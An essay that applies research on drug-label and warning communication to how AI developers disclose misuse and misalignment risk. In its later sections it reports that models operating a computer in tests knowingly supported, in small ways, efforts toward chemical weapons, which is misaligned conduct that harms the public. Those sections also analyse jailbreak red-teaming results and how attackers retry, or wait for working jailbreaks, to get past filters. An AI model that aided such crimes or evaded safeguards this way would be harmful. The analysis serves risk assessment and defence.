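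In a national trial, 231 adults compared two heartburn drugs. They all saw advertisements for both, along with either drug facts boxes or the usual small print. Of those who saw the boxes, 68% chose the better drug, compared with 31% of those who saw the small print. Matthew Wiencke's *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"* reports that 70% of the box group and 8% of the small-print group recognized that this drug was "a lot more effective".

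In a second trial, on drugs that prevent heart disease, 72% of people with the box correctly identified how much a statin reduced the risk of a heart attack, compared with 9% of people without it. Wiencke reports that 65% of the people without the box overestimated the benefit at least tenfold.

The boxes had an unfair advantage in these trials because they contained figures that the advertisements and small print left out. Schwartz and Woloshin also own shares in Informulary, a company they co-founded, so an independent test was valuable. Brick and colleagues ran one with 2,305 UK residents and registered their methods in advance. Participants read about antibiotics for ear infections or about flu vaccines, in either a fact box or ordinary text, and both formats gave the same information on each topic.

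People who saw the box answered 79.6% of the questions correctly, and people who read the text answered 69.7% correctly. The box helped at every level of education. The gain is smaller than in the earlier trials, but it comes from the layout alone. The box did not affect trust or treatment decisions. Brick and colleagues had expected this because neither treatment was clearly right or wrong.

About six weeks later, the box group answered 29.8% of the questions from memory and the text group 27.7%. Hardly anyone in either group could recall an exact number. A journalist or official who read a system card last month will probably remember little beyond the general impression, so a developer has to get that impression right as well as the figures.

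Schwartz and Woloshin's experiment on uncertainty may be the most useful of these for AI. Some participants read a short note explaining that a drug can improve a measurement, such as cholesterol, without preventing heart attacks. With the note, 71% chose the drug that did prevent heart attacks, compared with 59% without it. Another note, explaining that new drugs have less of a safety record, raised the share choosing an older, equally effective drug from 34% to 53%.

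A virology exam, like a cholesterol reading, measures something related to the harm rather than the harm itself. The drug trials suggest that readers would use a one-sentence note next to the score, such as "This test uses written questions, so a high score does not show that a beginner could do the laboratory work." Reassuring results would also need a note.

### Positive wording and the placebo trial

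*Can Positive Framing Reduce Nocebo Side Effects?* describes a study in which some patients having a flu vaccine read that "sixty in 100 people will not get a sore arm" and others read the equivalent statement that "40 in 100 people will get a sore arm". Three days later, those who had read the positive version reported fewer side effects and had missed less work.

Yang and colleagues report another trial, in which healthy volunteers took a placebo after being told it was a well-known medicine. Among those whose leaflet described how many people would have side effects, 54.5% blamed the tablet for symptoms, compared with 39.2% of those whose leaflet described how many people would not. Because the tablet contained no drug, at least part of the difference must have come from what people expected. Doctors call this a nocebo effect, the harmful counterpart of a placebo effect. Among people who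 reported symptoms, the positive wording did not reduce the number of symptoms or their severity.

Doctors have a medical reason to prefer positive wording about side effects, because worrying about a headache can bring one on and positive wording can spare patients real discomfort. AI developers have no such reason, since a reader's worry about a biological attack doesn't help the attacker. An alarming announcement might give someone the idea of trying, but that would be the attacker's decision rather than an effect of the reader's worry. Positive wording about misuse would change only how safe people feel, and developers have a commercial interest in people feeling safe.

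The fairest solution is to report both refusals and failures to refuse. For OpenAI's test of cyberattack jailbreaks, that would mean stating that GPT-6 Astra refused 915 of every 1,000 attempts and failed to refuse 85, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 590 and failed to refuse 410. Readers can then see that Astra is much better and that a persistent attacker would still get through.

### Intelligence estimates and climate reports

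Experts and officials misread probability words too. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the CIA analyst Sherman Kent recalled a 1951 US intelligence estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what this meant, Kent put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase with him, and their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

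They had agreed on a phrase without noticing that they disagreed about the risk. A developer's safety team could easily do the same with "low". To guard against this, the team could have each member write down a probability before anyone proposes a word, then publish the spread of estimates.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, defines its probability terms numerically. "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, and "very unlikely" means at most 10%. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), David Budescu and colleagues tested how members of the public in 24 countries understood these terms. Readers took them to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range next to each term brought readers' answers closer to the official meaning.

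This is more encouraging than the research on leaflets, where a word with a number sometimes did no better than the word alone. But the questions differed. A patient who reads "common" may be estimating their own risk, while someone reading about sea levels has no personal risk to estimate. In both fields, defining a word in a separate guide didn't make readers use the definition. A developer that wants "low" to mean less than 1% should print "less than 1%" every time it uses the word, or leave the word out.

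### What "low" might mean in a system card

None of these experiments covered the misuse of an AI model, so their lessons apply only partly. "Rare" describes a frequency, but "low risk" can describe the probability, the expected damage or the developer's view that the risk is acceptable. Because Anthropic gives no range for "low", researchers could measure how much readers disagree about its meaning but couldn't determine which readers were right.

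Readers of an AI risk disclosure may not err in the same direction as patients, who overestimated "rare" side effects partly because they were thinking about their own bodies. A busy official who sees that a distant catastrophe has a "low" risk might well read no further. For a harm on this scale, dismissing the risk could be a more serious mistake than overestimating it.

Anthropic's August estimate for a catastrophe with a new biological weapon, which thezvi gives as 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, shows how much one word can hide. A developer could publish this finding in three ways:

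- **As a word:** "The risk is low."
- **As a range:** "We estimate the chance at between 0.005% and 2% over the next ten years."
- **As a frequency:** "If the next ten years could happen 100,000 times, we would expect this catastrophe in between 5 and 2,000 of them."

On the European scale, the bottom of this range would be "very rare" and the top would be "common", so Anthropic's estimate covers four of the scale's five words. The word also depends on the time period. Two percent per decade is about 0.2% per year, which would change "common" to "uncommon" without changing the risk.

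The range is the most informative of the three versions because readers can see that the top is 400 times the bottom. But they can't tell which part of the range Anthropic finds most plausible. Someone who averages the two ends gets about 1%, while someone who takes their geometric mean gets 0.1%. In a trial on the cancer drug tamoxifen, described by Yang and colleagues, readers did better with exact frequencies than with ranges for two of four side effects. Adding a best estimate to the range would probably help here.

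For a one-off catastrophe, a percentage labeled as a judgement is more honest than a frequency such as "1 in 100,000", because nobody can count 100,000 versions of the next decade. Some readers may take the frequency to mean that someone has run a huge simulation. In the fact box trial, 7.9% of the people who left comments mentioned sample size, and many of them thought that "out of 100" meant the researchers had studied only 100 people. Frequencies suit things that testers have counted, such as refusals.

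A drug facts box would show the risk without the product, but all three versions leave it out because Anthropic's totals don't separate out Claude's contribution. A better statement, with invented numbers, might read: "Over the next ten years, we put the chance of this catastrophe at 10 in 10,000 without our models and 12 in 10,000 with them. These are judgements, and our experts' estimates of the increase ranged from 0 to 15 in 10,000." A regulator could question the estimated increase, and a journalist could report it without interpreting "low". If the developer can't estimate the increase, it could write "not known", as European leaflets do, and describe what its tests found.

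## Whether prominent warnings change behavior as intended

Readers can understand a warning and still respond in ways its writer did not intend. When the FDA put a boxed warning on antidepressants, it wanted doctors to watch young patients more closely. Instead, doctors prescribed fewer antidepressants, even to middle-aged adults. Researchers still disagree about whether young people died as a result.

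### The antidepressant warning

The FDA pooled 24 short trials in which more than 4,400 children and adolescents took an antidepressant or a placebo. About 4% of those on an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behavior, compared with 2% of those on a placebo, according to the FDA's *Suicidality in Children and Adolescents Being Treated With Antidepressant Medications*. The relative risk was 1.95, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.28 to 2.98, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

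No one in the trials died by suicide, and most of the events were suicidal thoughts rather than attempts. This is only partly reassuring, because most of the trials excluded actively suicidal patients and participants usually saw clinicians very regularly (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020, *Duty to Warn*). Patients in ordinary practice may be at greater risk and get less attention.

In mid-2003, the FDA advised against giving the antidepressant paroxetine to depressed young people until it had examined more data. In October 2003 it issued a broader advisory about antidepressants. A year later it ordered the boxed warning, which companies had to print on every antidepressant from January 2005. In May 2007 it extended the warning to adults up to age 24.

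In the box, the FDA told doctors to weigh the risk against the patient's need and to watch closely for worsening symptoms. It did not tell them to stop prescribing. It wanted families to observe the patient daily and doctors to stay in frequent contact, especially in the first few months. In a reply quoted in the Cato Institute's *Tragic Unintended Consequence*, the agency says it thought this needed a box because a patient who gets worse soon after starting treatment may be reacting to the drug, and a doctor who doesn't know this might assume the drug is too weak and raise the dose.

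Newspapers simplified the FDA's warning about antidepressants. *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) quotes a Washington Post headline, "FDA confirms antidepressants raise children's suicide risk". Many stories also relied on anecdotes. A parent who read only the headline would not have learned that the extra risk was about 2 in 100, that it was mostly a risk of suicidal thoughts, or that the FDA wanted closer monitoring.

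### How to measure the response to a warning

Researchers can't randomly assign who sees a national warning, so they use interrupted time-series analysis, which compares what happened after the warning with a projection of the earlier trend.

Suppose that doctors wrote 100, 110 and 120 prescriptions in the three years before a warning and 120 in the year after it (the numbers are invented). Compared with the earlier average of 110, prescribing rose. But the trend pointed to 130, so the warning may have prevented 10 prescriptions. In its simplest form, the calculation fits this equation to the data:

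*Y* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*t* + *b*₂*W* + *b*₃*s* + error

Here *Y* is the outcome, *t* is the time since the data begin, *W* is 0 before the warning and 1 after it, and *s* is the time since the warning. The trend before the warning is *b*₁. Researchers are mainly interested in *b*₂, the jump or drop at the warning, and *b*₃, the change in slope afterwards.

A sharp change in a trend when a warning is issued is much better evidence of the warning's effect than two trends that move together over a decade. But the method assumes that the old trend would have continued without the warning, and it can't separate the warning's effect from the effects of anything else that happened at the same time. For antidepressants, the label and the news coverage arrived together, so Lu and colleagues measured their combined effect.

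They used quarterly records from 11 US health plans for 2000 to 2010, leaving out the five quarters in which the FDA was issuing its warnings. The table gives their estimates for late 2006, compared with what the earlier trends predicted:

| Age group | Relative fall in antidepressant use | Absolute fall per 100,000 people | Relative change in poisonings with psychiatric drugs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
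| 10 to 17 | 31.0% | 696 | Up 21.7% |
| 18 to 29 | 24.3% | 1,216 | Up 33.7% |
| 30 to 64 | 14.5% | 1,621 | Up 5.2%, not statistically significant |

Lu and colleagues used these poisonings as a stand-in for suicide attempts. They found no change in deaths by suicide in any age group.

Adults were meant to be the comparison group because the warning did not concern them, but their antidepressant use also fell, and by more in absolute terms than adolescents' use. The study covered about 1.1 million adolescents, 1.4 million young adults and 5 million older adults. Multiplying these numbers by the absolute falls gives roughly 8,000 fewer adolescents on antidepressants in a quarter, 17,000 fewer young adults and 81,000 fewer older adults. The FDA had not yet extended the warning to young adults, so more than nine in ten of the people affected were outside the warning's target group.

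A likely reason for this spillover is that the box appeared on the label whatever the patient's age, and the FDA also required it in television and print advertising. A 50-year-old who heard the word "suicide" in an advertisement may not have noticed the words "children and adolescents".

### The evidence that the warning did harm

Soumerai and colleagues (2024), in *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings*, reviewed 34 studies of what happened after the warnings and based their conclusions on the 11 that met their design criteria for reducing bias. According to MDedge's *FDA Antidepressant Warnings Tied to Increase in Suicidality*, doctor visits for depression and depression diagnoses had been rising before the warnings, then fell by 20% to 45%. Antidepressant use fell by 20% to 50%. In three studies, poisonings and suicides among young patients had been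 flat or falling before the warnings and rose abruptly afterwards.

Only one of the 11 studies measured whether doctors monitored patients more closely, which was the purpose of the warning. It found no increase in monitoring. Fewer than 5% of young patients were seen as often as the FDA recommended, the same rate as before the warning.

The American Pharmacists Association's *The potential danger of unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings* reports that the review contained 35 adverse findings, 8 neutral ones and none in the intended direction. This tally is less conclusive than it sounds, because one study can supply several findings and the count of intended effects will be low when only one study looked for the main one. Soumerai helped write both the review and the study by Lu and colleagues, so the review is not an independent assessment.

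Still, it is plausible that doctors didn't increase monitoring. Many don't have time for frequent contact with every young patient, and not prescribing takes no time. The Cato Institute, a think tank that wants the FDA to remove the box, adds that not prescribing was also safer legally, because a doctor sued after a patient's suicide could cite the warning to defend withholding the drug but not to defend prescribing it. If this explanation is right, doctors understood the box well enough and chose the easiest way to comply with it.

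### The opposing case

Spielmans and colleagues reject the claim that the warning caused suicides. Much of their criticism concerns an influential 2007 study by Robert Gibbons and colleagues, who linked a 14% rise in US youth suicide between 2003 and 2004 to falling prescriptions. The FDA didn't order the boxed warning until October 2004, too late to explain a rise over the whole year. Gibbons and colleagues also predicted a further increase in 2005, but the rate barely changed.

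Spielmans and colleagues object that Lu and colleagues' study relied on poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which are a poor substitute for a count of suicide attempts. When researchers checked this measure against US data, about a third of the poisonings were not suicide attempts, and the measure missed most real attempts. Lu and colleagues cited a more favorable accuracy figure from Canada. Spielmans and colleagues also find it illogical that people with less access to psychiatric drugs would overdose on them more often. This objection is weaker, because most of the poisonings involved tranquilizers, which a person could get without an antidepressant prescription.

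The two sides also describe the same fall in prescribing very differently. Lu and colleagues emphasize that adolescents' use fell by 31%, while Spielmans and colleagues emphasize that it fell by less than one percentage point. Both are right, because the old trend implied that about 2.3% of adolescents would be taking an antidepressant and about 1.6% were, or 7 fewer in every 1,000. Similarly, Lu and colleagues estimated that poisonings rose by 21.7%, which meant about 77 additional poisonings among 2.5 million young people. Readers given only the percentage could easily fail to guess how few that was.

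The Cato Institute attributes a much larger number of extra deaths to the warning, 2,365 among children and 3,593 among young adults. Researchers reached these figures by assuming that youth suicide, which had fallen from 1990 to 2002, would have kept falling at the same pace until 2010. If the decline was already ending, the true number is lower and could be zero.

Lu and colleagues' study found no change in adolescent suicide deaths, but this result is also inconclusive. At the rates the study reports, about 3 to 9 adolescents in its health plans died by suicide each quarter, so a modest increase would be hard to detect.

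*A Call for Evidence Based Fear Free Practice* (2025), published on Mad in America, a website critical of psychiatric drugs, dismisses the 2024 review as based on "correlational and ecological data". Ecological data compare whole populations without following individuals. The criticism understates the value of an abrupt break in a long trend as evidence. But it is right about the most important gap, which is that these studies can't establish whether the young people who were poisoned or died had gone without treatment.

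### Australia, Japan and Europe

Other countries issued similar but less prominent warnings, which should help separate the effect of the warning from other changes in the United States. The results don't fully fit either side's account.

In 2005, Australia's regulator changed the wording of its leaflets but did not require a boxed warning. Whitely, Raven and Jureidini (2020), in *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians*, report that between 2008 and 2018 the rate at which young Australians received antidepressants rose by about 66% and their suicide rate by about 49%. If more prescribing reliably prevented suicide, the suicide rate should have fallen. However, this compares two rising trends, the kind of evidence Spielmans and colleagues criticize when it favors the drugs. More distress among young people could have raised both. Whitely and colleagues acknowledge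 they can't isolate any one cause.

They also describe an audit at a leading Australian youth clinic in 2007, two years after the leaflets changed. Staff had monitored for suicidal behavior in only 30% of the young people taking antidepressants. There is no earlier figure to compare this with, but close monitoring was clearly not routine even at a specialist clinic.

Japan added a precaution about young people to its antidepressant labels in October 2007. Ogino and Schmidt (2020), in *Impact of class-level labelling change on prescriptions of antidepressants for adolescents*, used interrupted time-series analysis to compare insurance records from before and after the change. Average prescribing fell only among adult men, from 1,571 to 1,475 per 100,000 a month. It rose among adult women and among adolescents of both sexes, the group the precaution was meant to protect. They found no clear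 link between the label and suicide rates, but they had only three years of suicide data from before the change, too few for a proper time-series analysis.

The rise in prescribing to Japanese adolescents may be due to changes in the database, which grew more than fivefold while the average age of the adolescents in it rose from 12.9 to 16.9. Older teenagers are more likely to need antidepressants, so prescribing could have risen even if doctors had become more cautious with each patient. The fall among adult men looks like another case of spillover. It is harder to explain by age, because the average age of the adults changed much less.

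*A 10-Year Analysis of the Effects of Media Coverage of Regulatory Warnings* links periods of intense news coverage in Britain and the Netherlands to temporary changes in the use of the most common type of antidepressant, particularly among the young. Use doubled between 2000 and 2010. In the United States, by contrast, Soumerai and colleagues describe sustained reductions. One possible reason is that Americans kept seeing the boxed warning and hearing it in advertisements after news coverage faded, but no study has isolated this effect.

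### Where the dispute stands

The trial finding has held up fairly well. In the Psychiatry at the Margins interview *Antidepressants and the Tangle of Treatment-Related Suicidality*, the suicide researcher Martin Plöderl says that later reviews have continued to find more suicidal thoughts or behavior among young people on antidepressants than among those on a placebo. The Cato Institute wrongly describes the original data as lacking statistical significance, since the confidence interval of 1.28 to 2.98 excludes 1.

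But an increase in suicidal thoughts during a short trial doesn't have to mean more deaths. *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?* (Pies and Dawson, 2026) concludes that studies following individual patients point to an overall protective effect in adults and no increase in suicide deaths among young people. If that is right, the fall in adult prescribing was probably harmful, because those adults lost a protective treatment and gained nothing from a warning about teenagers.

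There is strong evidence that antidepressant use in the United States fell after the warnings and that the decline spread to adults. Weaker but consistent evidence suggests that monitoring did not improve. Whether the warnings increased suicides remains unresolved, so the case does not establish that warnings kill.

Regulators haven't agreed on an answer. In October 2026, while critics in the United States were asking the FDA to remove its boxed warning, Britain's medicines regulator announced that it would add one about suicidal thoughts and behavior to patient leaflets (MHRA, 2026). It also expects companies to put a card in or on each pack explaining when and how to get help. The regulator said the aim was "not to discourage use" and urged patients not to stop treatment without medical advice. The FDA had good intentions too, so Britain will need to measure prescribing and monitoring to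 learn whether its version works better. The card may help because it gives patients something to do other than refuse the medicine.

### Warnings on other drugs

Antidepressant warnings might be an unusual case, since few subjects frighten parents more than suicide. Stacie Dusetzina and colleagues reviewed 49 studies covering 16 drugs or drug groups in *Impact of FDA Drug Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors* (2012). About a third of the studies concerned antidepressants. When the FDA recommended closer monitoring, doctors generally prescribed less of the drug and increased monitoring only modestly and briefly. Warnings aimed at one group of patients often affected others. Some warnings had large, immediate effects, but many had delayed effects or none.

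The FDA has had more success when it simply wanted doctors to prescribe less. In 2005, it warned that a newer class of antipsychotic drugs increased the risk of death in elderly patients with dementia. It had never approved the drugs for these patients. In *Impact of FDA Black Box Advisory on Antipsychotic Medication Use* (2010), Ray Dorsey and colleagues found that use among people with dementia, which had been rising, fell by 19% the following year, while overall use fell by only 2%. Most of the response was among the patients the FDA had warned about, but overall use had also been growing quickly before the warning, so there may have been some spillover to other patients here too.

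The difference between the two cases suggests that a warning works best when the intended response is also the easiest one. Doctors could comply with the dementia warning by not writing a prescription, but they could comply with the antidepressant warning only by writing one and then finding time for extra appointments.

Hormone therapy for menopause shows how hard it is to separate the effect of a boxed warning from the effect of news coverage. The FDA added boxed warnings in 2003, but women had already begun giving up the treatment after a large trial made headlines in July 2002. In November 2025, the agency announced that it would remove the boxed warnings about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia from these products. Critics had long blamed those warnings for discouraging women who would benefit. If use now recovers, publicity about the removal will be part of the reason.

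### Too many warnings

A prominent warning can also fail because readers have seen too many like it. In *A Quantitative Analysis of Adverse Events and "Overwarning" in Drug Labeling* (2011), Jon Duke and colleagues counted the side effects on more than 5,000 US drug labels and found an average of about 70 per label, with 525 on one label. A doctor can't discuss 70 side effects with a patient, or easily pick out the few that should change a decision.

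Boxed warnings are more selective than full labels, but they are not rare. Whitely and colleagues cite a count of 20 boxed warnings that the FDA issued between January and September 2005 for drugs sold in both the United States and Australia. The Australian regulator issued equivalent warnings for only five of these drugs. Regulators can thus respond to the same evidence with the most prominent warning in one country and a line in a leaflet in another.

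The effect of constant warnings is clearest in computer alerts, which many hospital systems use to interrupt doctors when a prescription might be unsafe. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), a research review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues, found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. Many of the overrides were sensible, because the alert was irrelevant to the patient or the doctor already knew about the problem. But doctors who get used to dismissing alerts may also dismiss an important one.

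Customers could also come to ignore OpenAI's High level for biology and cybersecurity, now that the company applies it even to its cheapest new model. The comparison isn't exact, because alerts interrupt a doctor many times a day, while a customer may see a model's grade only once. But a company that wants customers to act on a warning should reserve the most prominent position in the model card for findings that require customers to do something, and put the rest in the body.

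### What the press did with Anthropic's findings

Nobody appears to have published a study of AI risk disclosures comparable to the research on drug warnings. The available evidence is anecdotal, and two of the more instructive examples are articles from the same news outlet.

In February 2026, Axios covered Anthropic's assessment of whether its models might commit sabotage, under the headline *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns*. The alarming phrase came from Anthropic's own text. In certain tests where the models operated a computer, they had knowingly supported, "in small ways", efforts toward chemical weapons and other such crimes. The headline left out the words "in small ways", which the article included.

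The article also confuses two risks. Its headline is about people misusing Claude, but the rating it gives further down is for harmful actions that models take largely on their own. A reader could wrongly conclude that Anthropic had rated the risk of Claude helping with chemical weapons. Newspapers similarly changed the meaning of the FDA's announcement by reporting "suicidal thinking and behavior" as "suicide risk".

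In February, Axios gave Anthropic's sabotage rating as "low, but not negligible", when it was "very low but not negligible". The missing "very" hardly mattered until August, when Axios's article on that month's risk report led with an unreleased model and Anthropic's decision to raise its rating for misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low". Someone who relied on Axios for both reports would have read that the risk was "low" and then that it had risen to "low".

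The August article does not mention the finding on biological weapons. Anthropic had estimated the chance of a catastrophe with a new weapon at up to 1 in 50 per decade, which most people would probably consider more important than a small change in wording about misalignment. But journalists can report a change more easily than a level of risk, and a long report gives them many findings to choose from. If Anthropic wanted the biological estimate in the news, it needed to put it at the top with a plain explanation.

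The same outlet appears to have made opposite errors in these articles, with a false alarm in February and an omission in August that could have encouraged complacency. The articles can't show how most journalists handle such reports, let alone what readers believed or did afterwards.

### Why official and market reactions are hard to interpret

Governments, customers and investors also respond to new models, but they respond to the model itself as well as the warning. A bank that tightens its security after hearing about Claude Mythos Preview or GPT-6 Astra may have read the developer's disclosure, or it may have seen that the model can find flaws in software like its own. A fall in a security company's share price could mean that investors fear more attacks or that they expect AI to replace the company's product. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organizations to reassess their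 resilience, but its advice followed the AI Security Institute's tests of Astra and its successor rather than OpenAI's system card.

Astra does allow one cleaner measurement. For nearly four weeks in August and early September, customers could read OpenAI's warning about Astra but could not yet use the model. OpenAI could check its records to see whether, based on earlier trends, security teams applied for vetted access more than expected or existing customers used older models less than expected. Such a drop in the use of older models would be spillover, since the warning was not about them.

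The warning may have affected a competitor as well. In August, Axios quoted an analyst who found it notable that Anthropic had not committed to an internal pause while OpenAI was slowing Astra's release. One opinion is weak evidence about the market, but a developer that publishes a warning and acts on it could pressure its rivals to explain why they aren't doing the same, a benefit with no close equivalent in medicine.

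A candid warning could also lead cautious customers to switch to an AI developer that never tested for the risk. Dusetzina and colleagues found particularly large falls in use when the FDA warned about a single drug, with patients sometimes switching to another drug of the same kind. The FDA's antidepressant warning covered the whole class, so no company could gain by keeping quiet. AI developers write their own warnings, so one that keeps quiet could gain customers. If its safeguards were weaker, the public might be less safe even though those customers felt safer.

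Readers may suspect that an AI developer's warning is a boast, which is rarely a problem for drug warnings such as the boxed warning about suicide. A statement that a model can break into well-defended systems also advertises the model. Axios's February article mentions the long-running argument that AI leaders exaggerate the danger to get regulation that suits them. A reader who believes this may dismiss an accurate warning. Testing by outsiders can reduce this suspicion, because they gain nothing from sales of the model.

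The two fields also differ in who is harmed by a mistake. A depressed teenager who refuses treatment because of the boxed warning is the person most likely to suffer. A student who stops using a chatbot after reading about "heinous crimes" loses some convenience, and the chance of an attack stays the same. For ordinary users, a false alarm about misuse is therefore usually less harmful than one about a medicine. But it can do more harm when a vaccine laboratory gives up a useful tool, or when a hospital stops its security staff from using a model to find flaws that attackers are also looking for.

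A developer could reduce that harm by telling each of these readers what to do. For the hospital, a line like "Security teams can keep using this model, but should apply for vetted access and log its use" would be more helpful than "Critical" alone. The application and logging would also have to be easy. If applying took months, the hospital would probably avoid the model, as many doctors did with antidepressants.

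## Whether misuse risk can be measured like a side effect

A company measures how often a drug causes a rash by giving the drug to some patients and a placebo to others, then counting the rashes in each group. It knows how many people took the drug, so it can turn the count into a rate. The placebo group shows how many people would have had a rash anyway. Publishing the rate doesn't change how the drug acts on the skin, so last year's rate is a good estimate of next year's.

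None of these advantages apply to measuring the misuse of an AI model. Nobody knows how many people have sought a model's help with a weapon, so there is no denominator for calculating a rate. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists used Claude for risky biology research. Those five could be nearly all such cases or a small fraction of them, and better monitoring would raise the count even if misuse stayed the same.

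The victims of misuse are also different people from the users. A patient who gets a rash knows which pill they took before it and can tell a doctor, but the victims of an attack may never have used the model, and investigators may never learn that the attacker did. Patients also accept a drug's risks in return for a benefit to themselves, so a label that gives a risk of 1 in 10,000 helps them decide whether to take it. The same figure in a system card describes a danger to people who can't choose whether to accept it.

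Finally, any measured rate may soon be out of date because attackers and developers both adapt. In one experiment, Anthropic trained a new filter on variations of earlier attacks, and the share of later attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new filter took less than an hour. Attackers can then look for something it misses. Anthropic wrote in May 2025 that the risk of AI-assisted weapons "cannot be quantified in a way that is grounded in solid real-world statistics".

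### Residual risk as a product

A developer can still break the risk into parts and estimate each one. Over a given period:

residual risk = *N* × *b* × *u* × *H*

Here *N* is the number of attackers who seriously try, and *b* is the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards. The model then adds *u* to that attacker's chance of success, and *H* is the harm a successful attack would do. This table uses invented numbers for a period of ten years:

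| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attackers who try (*N*) | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| Chance of getting past the safeguards (*b*) | 1% | 5% | 25% |
| Added chance of success (*u*) | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Deaths from a successful attack (*H*) | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| **Expected deaths** | **0.002** | **10** | **50,000** |

No single range looks absurd for a question this uncertain, yet the highest result is 25 million times the lowest.

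All four factors are unlikely to be at the same extreme. Suppose that each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, that errors in one factor are unrelated to errors in the others, and that each uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The width of the combined range is then

*w* = √(*w*₁² + *w*₂² + *w*₃² + *w*₄²)

with each width measured in powers of ten. Here the widths are 2, 1.4, 2 and 2, so *w* is about 3.7. The result still covers a 5,400-fold range, from about 0.14 expected deaths to about 740. The average over all the possibilities is about 300 deaths, 30 times the middle estimate, because a few very bad combinations dominate it. A developer could honestly report 10 or 300 from the same table.

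In reality the factors are related, so a calculation from averages can be badly wrong. Suppose 95 novices each have a 1% chance of getting past the filters, and the model's help would raise their chance of a successful attack by 0.1 percentage points. Five skilled teams each have a 40% chance of getting past the filters and would gain 5 points. Adding up the two groups gives 0.1 extra successful attacks. Multiplying 100 attackers by the average chance of getting past the filters and the average gain gives 0.01, which is too low because the attackers best able to defeat the filters would also gain most.

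Real estimates vary widely too. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 forecasters, 47 of them experts in biosecurity or virology, how likely humans were to cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The question included laboratory accidents, so this figure isn't an estimate of misuse alone.

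The survey also suggests how much of this risk the forecasters attributed to novices' laboratory skills. The median forecast was 0.3% if 5% of novices with AI could complete the core laboratory tasks, 0.7% if 25% could, and 1.3% if half could. These forecasts lie close to a straight line that starts at 0.2% when no novice succeeds. The forecasters therefore seem to attribute about two-thirds of the present risk to other causes, presumably including accidents and expert attackers.

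A developer can make some claims despite this uncertainty. If a new filter halves *b* and nothing else changes, it halves the risk, whatever the values of *N*, *u* and *H*. A developer therefore needs much less evidence to write "this filter stops half of the attempts that used to succeed" than to write "the remaining risk is low". But attackers may respond to the filter, so the developer can't assume that nothing else will change.

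### When nobody has succeeded yet

Developers often report that no tester defeated the filters, or that no one has used the model in a catastrophic attack. Medical statisticians interpret zero counts with the rule of three. If none of *n* patients has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence.

The rule estimates how high the rate could be without making zero cases surprising. If each patient has a chance *p* of the side effect, the chance that none of *n* patients has it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 2.996/*n*, which rounds to 3/*n*. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has liver failure, the rate could still be 1 in 1,000.

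Past cases are a reliable guide to future risk only if the cases are independent and future cases resemble past ones. Drug side effects come close enough to meeting these conditions, since one patient's liver failure doesn't make the next patient's more likely. Misuse doesn't, because attackers learn from failed attempts and from one another.

In an early study, Anthropic had 405 invited testers attack its filters for an estimated 3,000 hours in total. None found a universal jailbreak that drew out about as much detail as an unguarded model would give. The rule of three puts each tester's chance of success below about 0.7%. Anthropic then held a public challenge with eight forbidden questions about chemical weapons. Four of the 339 people who got past the filters on the first question got answers to all eight, each after an estimated 33 hours or more.

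Success was rare in both exercises, but a low rate per person doesn't mean the overall risk is low. If 1,000 attackers each had a 0.7% chance of success, at least one would almost certainly succeed. That person could then post the method online for the others to use.

A large number of tests can also be less informative than it looks. Anthropic reported that its filters blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 prompts, but the prompts were all variations on 25 biology questions, made with known jailbreaks. A single new technique could work on many of them, so they provide much less evidence than 10,000 independent tests would.

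An attacker can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 0.3% chance of working, 1,000 attempts would give about a 95% chance of at least one success. A real attacker's chance might be higher, because attackers can learn from failed attempts, or lower, because the company might close the account.

Attackers can also choose when to act. Anthropic expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on no more than 10–20% of days. It argued that this would do attackers little good, because a novice would need help for weeks or months, but it was less sure about an attacker who could get a usable plan in one session. That attacker could wait for a day when a jailbreak worked, so safeguards that held 90% of the time could still fail to stop them.

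The rule of three is least helpful for catastrophes. Suppose 100 million people use a model for a year and none of them causes a catastrophe. The upper bound on the risk is 3 in 100 million per user, which across 100 million users comes to three catastrophes a year. The yearly bound would be three for any number of users, so a year without a catastrophe can't show that the yearly risk is low.

### Trials of uplift

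Researchers can measure *u* more directly than the other factors, through uplift trials. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed such a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic. The table sets it beside two larger trials published in 2026:

| Trial | People | Task | Result with AI compared with the internet alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Groups of 8 to 10 | Write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, in up to two days | 2.53 times the score with Claude Opus 4, 1.70 times with Claude Sonnet 4; no interval for the ratios |
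| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | 57 | Eight sets of written and computer-based problems | 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Complete three core laboratory tasks, in eight weeks | 0.79 times the success rate (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |

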